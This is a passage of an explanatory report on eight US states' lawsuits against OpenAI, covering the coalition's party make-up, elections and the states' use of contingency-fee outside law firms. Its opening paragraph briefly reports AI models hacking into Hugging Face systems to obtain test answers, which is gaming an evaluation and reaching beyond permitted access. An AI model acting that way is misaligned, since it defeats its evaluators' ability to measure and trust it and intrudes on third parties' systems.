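OpenAI called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident" but said the models were only trying to get the test answers and had no broader malicious aim (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). It said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials but had not altered its public models or software.

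Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further by issuing a subpoena, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The attorneys general of Florida and Texas signed the letter but were not part of the October coalition. Florida's had already sued OpenAI when the coalition filed, and Texas's sued soon afterwards. Within the coalition, only Mayes and West Virginia's McCuskey had not signed the letter.

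The August letter concerned hacking and testing, but attorneys general of both parties had already worked together on children's safety. In August 2025, Bird joined a bipartisan group of 44 in writing to 12 AI companies, including OpenAI, about sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). That December, she joined another bipartisan letter asking OpenAI and other companies for better safeguards for vulnerable users (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025).

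Democrats and Republicans had shared the concern about children from the start, but only Republicans had signed the letter about the hack. The October suits combined the two subjects, and Mayes included both in her complaint.

### Why the group is small and mostly Republican

The 2025 letters make it unlikely that Democrats stayed out of the October suits because they thought chatbots were safe for children. In press coverage, none of the eight attorneys general has explained the party imbalance, so any explanation is an inference.

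Some Democrats may be waiting for the 42-member investigation led by New York, whose attorney general, Letitia James, is a Democrat, though no attorney general has publicly given this as a reason for holding back. The groups that sued Meta and TikTok investigated for about two years or more before suing. At least 13 Republican-led states are also in the OpenAI investigation, so waiting could explain why only eight states sued, but not why seven of them had Republican attorneys general.

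Not every Democrat waited to sue. California's Rob Bonta sued in November, accusing OpenAI of misleading people as well as endangering them, according to AP's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

There is better evidence that the coalition grew out of Bird's August group. Six of the seven Republicans who sued had signed her letter, and she hosted the announcement in October. Attorneys general who had just worked together on one complaint about OpenAI could easily have planned the next step together. The evidence is circumstantial, because public accounts don't show who proposed the lawsuits or who was invited to join. It also doesn't explain why other signatories, such as those from Indiana and Utah, didn't sue the same day.

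Bird's group doesn't explain how Mayes or McCuskey came to join. Private firms work for attorneys general of both parties, so the outside lawyers that the eight states share could have recruited them, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The imbalance may also reflect Republicans' tendency to sue first. Zweifel-Keegan sees the October suits as part of a trend of Republican attorneys general suing technology platforms, especially over children. Democrats have also sued Meta and TikTok in large numbers, but Republicans were often quicker to act alone. Most of the first states to sue TikTok, including Arkansas, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska and Utah, had Republican attorneys general. A larger, mostly Democratic group followed in October 2024. If the OpenAI litigation develops the same way, more Democrats will sue once the shared investigation has produced enough evidence.

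### What the party make-up could change

An attorney general's party could affect how the public sees the cases and how the federal government responds to them, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI broke the law.

Mayes, the only Democrat in the group, makes it harder to dismiss the suits as a Republican campaign against a Californian company. She has sued the Trump administration dozens of times, generally alongside other Democrats, so she is not a natural ally of Kobach or Labrador. But one Democrat gives the group less credibility than the 22 Democrats in the Meta litigation gave theirs. Bird, Kobach, Hilgers and McCuskey, who appeared at the announcement in Des Moines, are all Republicans.

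OpenAI hasn't publicly accused the attorneys general of partisanship, and the wider litigation would make that accusation difficult. If Florida, Texas and California are included, nine Republicans and two Democrats have sued the company on behalf of their states. One of the Democrats is the attorney general of California, where OpenAI is based.

The Republican majority could matter more in Washington. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The eight states rely mainly on general consumer protection statutes, which are poor targets for such a challenge because they apply equally to other businesses, such as car dealers. The order also told officials to propose legislation that would override state AI rules but leave child safety laws in place. Nebraska's design code for children's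 services and much of the states' case are therefore relatively safe politically.

The states' requests to halt testing and restrict self-improving models are more exposed to federal opposition. A court order granting them would look much like state regulation of AI development, which the administration wants to limit. The Justice Department can file a statement of its views in a state court even when the federal government isn't a party to the case. Filing in support of OpenAI would be politically awkward for a Republican administration, because it would mean opposing seven Republican attorneys general.

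Some of the Republicans have been careful to present the suits as compatible with the administration's goals. Hilgers said that the country "must win the race for artificial intelligence" but that AI companies "cannot deceive or misinform customers" (Adams, 2026, *Nebraska Attorney General sues OpenAI, creator of ChatGPT, for harming children*). According to Opsahl, McCuskey told the audience in Iowa that American AI would be better than China's and safe for children.

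Republican attorneys general have also opposed federal limits on state AI laws before. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, and the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. A Republican majority may make federal opposition to the suits less likely, but the states and the federal government could still disagree.

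### The 2026 elections

The attorney general's office was on the ballot in six of the eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska) on November 3, 2026, less than three weeks after the states sued. Montana and West Virginia elect their attorneys general in presidential years, so Knudsen's and McCuskey's terms run until January 2029.

Six of the eight states elected an attorney general in 2026, but so did about 30 states overall, so that number is weak evidence that the attorneys general timed the suits to get publicity before the vote. Democrats were running too, so the election calendar doesn't explain why so few Democrats joined.

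The offices most likely to change party were those with the closest races in 2022. Mayes won Arizona by 280 votes out of about 2.5 million, and Bird and Kobach each won by less than two percentage points. Griffin, Hilgers and Labrador won easily. If a Republican replaced Mayes, the coalition would be entirely Republican. A Democrat in Bird's or Kobach's office would make it more balanced. Most coverage of the suits dates from October and includes no comment from any candidate who might take one over.

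A change of attorney general doesn't end a lawsuit, because the state is the plaintiff. The new attorney general can continue the case, settle it, replace the outside lawyers or ask the court to dismiss it. In 2019, Wisconsin's new Democratic attorney general, Josh Kaul, pulled the state out of a challenge to the Affordable Care Act that his Republican predecessor had joined.

Consumer cases are usually less vulnerable to a change of party in the attorney general's office, since neither party wants to appear lenient toward a company accused of harming children. Virginia joined the Meta litigation under a Republican attorney general, Jason Miyares. A Democrat, Jay Jones, succeeded him in January 2026, and Virginia still took part in the settlement that August.

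When Bird leaves office, her successor could drop Iowa's case without ending the other seven. The coalition would still lose the person who led the August inquiry and hosted the October announcement.

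## The outside law firms

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, was preparing a possible case against OpenAI before the Hugging Face hack and her August letter. On April 29, 2026, her chief deputy, Steven Blankinship, asked for permission to hire Kibler Fowler & Cave, a Los Angeles law firm, to investigate the company and perhaps sue it. According to the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), the firm would work for a contingency fee, so Iowa would pay it only if the case brought in money, usually by giving it a share.

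The date shows that Iowa was already considering a lawsuit before Florida sued and before the 42-state investigation sent its subpoena, though the August letter may have helped bring other states in.

Blankinship seems to have had a wider case in mind than the one Iowa brought. He expected "complex antitrust questions," but coverage of the October suits shows no sign of an antitrust claim. He also listed negligence among the possible wrongs, which would fit Iowa's separate count on the testing of agents if that turns out to be a negligence claim.

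### Which firms represent which states

Bernard and Hendrix report that all eight states share the same counsel. Kibler Fowler & Cave is the obvious candidate, but the Iowa letter is a request, not a signed contract, so it doesn't show that the firm got the work. No comparable document is known for the other seven states. Even if Iowa hired the firm, it could have hired others too, and the shared lawyers might come from one of those.

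The evidence is clearer for Florida, which is not one of the eight. Keller Postman announced in *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that it is Florida's outside counsel, meaning private lawyers who represent a state alongside or in place of its own staff. The firm also represented Texas in the facial recognition case that Meta settled for $1.4 billion.

PYMNTS has reported that at least six states had already used outside firms to sue technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025) also names six states: Texas and five that had used private firms against technology platforms in 2025. The two reports may not be connected.

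| State | Outside firms | Company sued | Among the eight suing OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Nachawati Law Group; Wade Kilpela Slade | Temu | Yes |
| Kentucky | Nachawati Law Group; Wade Kilpela Slade | Temu | No |
| Minnesota | Edelson | TikTok | No |
| Nebraska | Nachawati Law Group; Wade Kilpela Slade | Temu | Yes |
| Texas | Norton Rose Fulbright | Google | No |
| Utah | Edelson | TikTok | No |

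Only two of the eight states are on the list, and it doesn't show who represents them against OpenAI, since a state can use different firms for different cases. The list does show that a few firms get much of this work. The two firms that sued Temu, a Chinese shopping app, also won a contract with Oklahoma in November 2025, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Contract for Legal Services* (2025).

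### The tobacco suits

States began widely hiring private firms for big cases in the 1990s, when they sued the tobacco companies. Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, filed the first of those suits in 1994 to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers. His office couldn't afford a long lawsuit, so private lawyers, led by his law school classmate Richard Scruggs, paid for the case in return for a share of any winnings.

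More than 40 states eventually sued, mostly in their own courts. Ness Motley, a South Carolina firm that had worked on the Mississippi case, went on to represent more than two dozen states. The tobacco companies settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, and in November 1998 they agreed to pay the other 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years.

At the Iowa Capitol, Kobach cited the tobacco lawsuits as an example of attorneys general working together. They are a closer precedent than he said, because those states also filed separately and shared private lawyers, and most of them joined a common settlement. However, the tobacco states had strong evidence from the companies' internal documents, some of them leaked by a former law firm employee, while the eight states suing OpenAI have so far relied mainly on insiders' warnings.

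The tobacco cases also made the lawyers rich. In December 1998, arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion in fees to those who had represented Mississippi, Florida and Texas. The tobacco companies paid these fees on top of the states' settlements, but many people still questioned whether private lawyers should earn so much from public cases.

Motley Rice, the successor to Ness Motley, now represents states suing Meta and Snap, Bloomberg Government reports. Open Casebook's *State Attorneys General and Privacy, Antitrust, Outside Counsel* (2025) attributes the growth of state privacy cases partly to the fact that Congress often sets no national standards. Kobach gave a similar reason for the states' lawsuits against OpenAI.

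### How a state hires a firm

A state can ask firms to compete for a case, as Oklahoma did before it hired its two firms. But often a firm has the idea first. Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland who now represents companies, told Bloomberg Government that law firms "always shop cases to the AGs." They do this partly at conferences for attorneys general. A firm that has developed a theory against OpenAI can offer it to several states, which could easily lead to eight suits with the same text. There is no public evidence that the OpenAI cases began this way.

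Iowa normally requires competition when the attorney general hires a law firm on contingency. Under the Iowa Code's *Transparency in Private Attorney Contracts*, she has to use the state's usual procurement process unless she explains in writing why that isn't feasible. Blankinship's letter says that a procurement process is "not feasible under these unique circumstances" but doesn't say what the circumstances are.

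The law also requires a written finding that the arrangement is cost-effective and in the public interest. That finding has to cover the office's own resources, the difficulty of the work, how much experience the work needs and where the firm will do it. The letter covers difficulty and experience in some detail, but not location or what Bird's own staff could handle. Her office may have covered those points in a separate document.

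Blankinship sent his request to Iowa's Executive Council, which consists of the governor and four other statewide elected officials. He justified it by saying the case would involve new legal questions and many depositions and rounds of written argument. He recommended Kibler Fowler & Cave for its trial and appeal experience, including in consumer protection.

Hiring a firm doesn't automatically give it the right to appear in court. A lawyer from California normally needs an Iowa judge's permission to take part in a case there, usually alongside a lawyer licensed in Iowa. In each of the eight states, the attorney general's own staff can serve as the locally licensed lawyers.

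#### Who is in charge

Iowa requires a government attorney to keep complete control of the case and have a veto over the firm's decisions. A supervisor from the attorney general's office has to oversee the case personally and attend every settlement conference. Only the state can decide to settle. OpenAI can contact the lead government attorney without going through the firm.

Contracts in other states contain similar rules. One from the Indiana Attorney General requires the firm to get the office's approval before hiring any expert or investigator. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Legal Service Contract Review Request* (2025) appoints private lawyers as "Special Attorneys" who work alongside state staff. The attorney general can dismiss them at any time.

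#### Who pays the expenses

Expert witnesses, travel and document systems can cost millions of dollars in a case like this. In a typical contingency contract, the firm pays these expenses as they arise and is repaid from any award or settlement. If the state loses, the firm is usually not repaid. A state can also agree to pay some expenses itself.

Iowa makes firms keep detailed records of their expenses until at least four years after the contract ends, and the public can ask to see those records. The attorney general has to post a contingency contract online within five business days of signing it and report any fee within 15 days of paying it. Every February, she has to send the legislature a list of these contracts that names each firm. If Iowa has a contingency contract for the OpenAI case, it should appear in the list due by February 1, 2027.

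### The fee on a $100 million recovery

Iowa limits the firm's share, and the percentage falls as the recovery grows. Suppose Bird won or settled for $100 million. The most the firm could receive under the Iowa Code would be:

| Part of the recovery | Maximum rate | Maximum fee |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 25% | $2.5 million |
| Next $5 million | 20% | $1 million |
| Next $5 million | 15% | $750,000 |
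| Next $5 million | 10% | $500,000 |
| Remaining $75 million | 5% | $3.75 million |
| Total: $100 million | 8.5% on average | $8.5 million |

Iowa would keep at least $91.5 million, minus the firm's reasonable expenses, which don't count toward the fee limit. The schedule sets only a maximum, so the contract could set a lower fee.

A separate $50 million cap applies to the total fee, no matter how many firms Iowa hires or lawsuits it files. The cap matters only if Iowa recovers more than $930 million. The attorney general can ask the Executive Council to waive both the cap and the percentages, but she has to give 30 days' notice and all five members have to agree.

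Other states can pay outside firms far more. Norton Rose Fulbright could earn up to $371 million, about 27% of Texas's $1.38 billion settlement with Google, according to Bloomberg Government. Iowa's rules would have limited that fee to $50 million. Edelson's contracts typically give it 20%, or $20 million on a $100 million recovery. But Florida uses the same percentages and cap as Iowa, so they should apply to Keller Postman's fee from an OpenAI settlement.

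The recovery could also be much smaller, because Iowa law limits how many violations a court can count. With penalties of $40,000 each, the firm could get at most $10,000 for one violation and $200,000 for twenty, which is very little for years of work against one of the world's best-funded technology companies. Taking Iowa's case on these terms would make sense only if the firm expected a large settlement, another kind of monetary award, or money from other states' cases.

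### How shared lawyers make eight suits affordable

Much of the work in the OpenAI suits is the same in every state: collecting the company's public statements, interviewing insiders, finding experts and reading the documents OpenAI hands over. If the same lawyers do this for all eight states, they only have to do it once.

As an illustration, suppose the common work takes $8 million of lawyers' time and handling the case in each state's own court takes another $1 million. If eight states each did everything separately, the total would be:

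8 × ($8 million + $1 million) = $72 million

If they shared one firm, it would be:

$8 million + (8 × $1 million) = $16 million

Sharing lawyers reduces the cost of filing separately from $9 million to $2 million per state. A joint action would probably cost even less, because it would need only one set of hearings.

A contingency fee then moves the risk from the states to the firm. In this example, the firm would invest $16 million of its time, and no state would owe it a fee unless that state recovered money. At a rate of 25%, each state would have to recover $8 million for the firm to break even. In Iowa, that would take 200 violations at the general maximum penalty.

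Small states have the most to gain from sharing outside lawyers. Hilgers told Bloomberg Government in 2025 that his consumer team in Nebraska has "six or seven lawyers" on any given day. He said small states are more likely to use contingency fees because they don't want to risk taxpayers' money. He was talking about outside counsel in general, a year before the OpenAI suits. In Opsahl's account, neither he nor Bird mentioned cost or shared lawyers when they explained the separate filings at the Iowa Capitol. The idea that sharing lawyers helped persuade the states to file separately is therefore an inference. It is plausible because few offices of that size could easily run a case like this alone while keeping up with their other work.

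Shared counsel also helps explain the identical passages in the complaints. A shared firm can keep the cases consistent later by asking every court for similar orders and using the same experts. An attorney general who wanted to depart from the common approach could do so, but would have to pay for the extra work or persuade the firm to do it.

#### What the firm gains from separate suits

If one firm represents all eight states on contingency, it has its own reason to prefer separate suits. Filing separately makes it less likely that all eight states lose, without improving any single state's chances. This directly benefits the firm, which has a share in every case and so is much less likely to end up with nothing.

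This means an attorney general shouldn't treat the firm's advice on how to file as disinterested, but it doesn't show that a firm proposed the strategy. The extra hearings also cost the firm money, and it may not have contingency contracts with all eight states.

### Profit and public enforcement

Critics of contingency fees say the government shouldn't give its enforcement powers to someone who earns more by winning. A contingency lawyer who drops a weak case may lose everything already spent on it, while a public prosecutor loses no income.

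The California Supreme Court took this objection seriously in *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court* (1985). The city of Corona had hired a private lawyer, James Clancy, to bring nuisance cases, including one against an adult bookstore. He would earn $60 an hour if the city won and $30 if it lost. The court disqualified him because a lawyer who uses the government's power to stop a nuisance has to be neutral, and Clancy had a financial stake in the result.

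Later courts were more willing to accept contingency fees if public officials stayed in charge. In *State v. Lead Industries Association* (2008), Rhode Island used private firms to sue makers of lead paint. The state's Supreme Court overturned the state's win because public nuisance law didn't fit the case, but said the attorney general could hire lawyers on contingency as long as he kept full control of the important decisions. The firms had worked on the case for almost nine years, and the ruling wiped out their share of the expected award. If Rhode Island had paid them by the hour, taxpayers would have paid for that work.

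California narrowed its own rule in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), another lead paint case. The court let a group of counties and cities keep their contingency lawyers as long as government attorneys controlled the case, could overrule the private lawyers and made all settlement decisions. Iowa's 2012 law contains nearly the same conditions.

The court distinguished the paint companies from Clancy's bookstore, which had risked losing both its business and its freedom of speech. Lead paint had been illegal for decades, so the case couldn't stop the companies' current business, and it didn't threaten anyone's speech. OpenAI could say that it faces both risks, because the states want to halt its testing of advanced models and it may argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech. That is probably its best argument against the fee arrangement. But none of the eight courts has to follow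 the California ruling, and the states are also asking for ordinary civil penalties, which wouldn't close the company or restrict ChatGPT's answers.

Federal courts have been reluctant to find that contingency fees violate the Constitution. In *American Bankers Management v. Heryford* (2018), a company challenged a California district attorney's use of private firms, hired on contingency, to seek civil penalties in a consumer case. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Arizona, Idaho and Montana, ruled against the company. The judges compared the arrangement to one that courts have long allowed, in which private whistleblowers sue on the federal government's behalf and keep part of the money.

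West Virginia's highest court has also ruled on the state's use of private lawyers. In *State ex rel. Discover Financial Services v. Nibert* (2013), credit card companies tried to remove the lawyers whom an earlier attorney general had hired to sue them in Mason County, where McCuskey sued OpenAI. The court let the lawyers stay and confirmed that the attorney general could appoint them. That ruling would make a similar challenge by OpenAI difficult.

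#### Money instead of changes to the product

Even a legal contingency fee can influence what the lawyers want, because it comes out of the money a case recovers. An order that makes ChatGPT safer earns the firm nothing by itself. Bloomberg Government reports that Texas's settlement with Google, for example, didn't require the company to change its business practices.

A firm has reason to ask for limits on how OpenAI tests and develops models, because the threat of a court order imposing them could persuade the company to pay more. It has less reason to insist on those limits in a settlement. If OpenAI offered a large payment in exchange for dropping the request for outside monitors, the firm would benefit financially from accepting, even if the state thought the monitors were worth more than the money.

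Iowa's falling percentages reduce this problem, because the firm gets only five cents of each dollar above $25 million. The rule that only the state can settle protects against it more directly. Attorneys general also face voters and may prefer a large headline figure to a complicated set of safety rules, and paying the lawyers a salary wouldn't remove that pressure.

In *Privatizing Public Litigation* (2016), Margaret Lemos, a law professor at Duke, worries that hiring outside firms combines private incentives with powers that only governments have. The states suing OpenAI, unlike an ordinary law firm, can collect civil penalties for the public and represent millions of consumers without a judge's approval. Legislatures gave attorneys general those advantages on the assumption that they would act for the public, so it matters whether they or the outside firms make the decisions.

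### Campaign donations

Attorneys general need money for their campaigns, and law firms want contracts from them. Even without an explicit bargain, an attorney general may look more favorably on a firm that donates than on one that doesn't.

Pennsylvania hired a Houston firm on contingency, without competitive bidding, to sue Janssen over Risperdal, as Arkansas did. One of the firm's founders had given more than $90,000 to the campaign of Governor Ed Rendell, whose administration awarded the contract. Janssen asked the courts to disqualify the firm, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Commonwealth v. Janssen Pharmaceutica* (2010) that the company had no right to challenge the contract under the law it relied on. The court therefore didn't decide whether the donations were connected to the hiring.

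Dan Morales, the Texas attorney general who had sued the tobacco industry, tried to direct part of the lawyers' fees from the case to a friend who had done little work. He pleaded guilty to mail fraud and a tax offense in 2003 and went to prison.

Defenders of outside counsel point out that companies donate to attorneys general too, often through the two parties' associations of attorneys general. Banning contingency fees would leave that influence in place while making it harder for small states to sue. Disclosure and competitive bidding are more limited remedies. Disclosure lets voters compare lists of contracts and donors, and bidding gives the state a reason for its choice that doesn't depend on personal connections.

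Iowa has strong disclosure rules, but Blankinship proposed to skip the bidding. Nothing in his letter suggests that donations played a part, and a state may have good reasons to move quickly or to want a firm that already knows the subject. Still, competitive bidding would have made it easier for Bird to justify choosing this firm.

### Who really runs the cases

A contract can give the attorney general full control on paper while the firm does most of the work. Holly Melton, a lawyer who represents companies, told Bloomberg Government that outside counsel is often "sort of running the show." This objection is strongest for the states that most need outside help. Hilgers's six or seven consumer lawyers can read a draft and reject a settlement, but they have other cases and can't check every document in one this large.

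An attorney general can answer that supervising a firm doesn't require redoing its work. Companies also hire outside firms and have a few of their own lawyers manage them. The important question is whether the state makes the decisions that affect the public, such as which claims to bring and what settlement to accept. The differences between the eight complaints, such as Arkansas's negligence claim, are some evidence that the states made choices. But a firm could have suggested those differences, since it would want to use whatever each state's law allowed.

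Sharing a firm also creates a conflict of interest when the case settles. If OpenAI offered the eight states $500 million together, a larger share for Arizona would mean less for the others, and the firm would owe loyalty to all of them. Legal ethics rules in most states require each client to agree in writing to a group settlement after learning what the others will get. Each attorney general may also want staff lawyers, rather than the shared firm, to negotiate the split.

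Each state's control of its own lawsuit also helps protect it if another state loses. Under *Montana v. United States*, a party that directs someone else's lawsuit can be bound by the result.

### Whether OpenAI could challenge the arrangement

OpenAI hasn't complained about private lawyers in its reported statements on the October suits. The company could still raise the issue in court, most likely by asking a judge to disqualify the firm or order changes to its contract.

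To do that, OpenAI would first want to see the contracts. After Oregon's attorney general sued the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the company brought its own suit in July 2025 for documents about the state's use of plaintiffs' lawyers. It alleged that those lawyers were behind what it called Oregon's "regulation-by-ambush." OpenAI may not need to sue for records in Iowa, because the contract should be online and the firm has to make its expense records available on request.

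Winning would be harder, because courts have mostly asked whether a government attorney is in charge, and Iowa's law requires every contract to put one in charge. OpenAI would need evidence that the arrangement was different in practice, such as emails showing that the firm had made a settlement decision without asking the state. Those emails would often be confidential between lawyer and client, so a judge might not let OpenAI see them.

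A successful challenge probably wouldn't end the case either, because the state would remain the plaintiff. A judge could let the state rewrite the contract, pay the firm by the hour or continue with its own staff. But if one firm represents all eight states, losing it in one court could still hurt that state badly. Hilgers, for example, would have to pay for new lawyers or litigate against OpenAI with his own small team.
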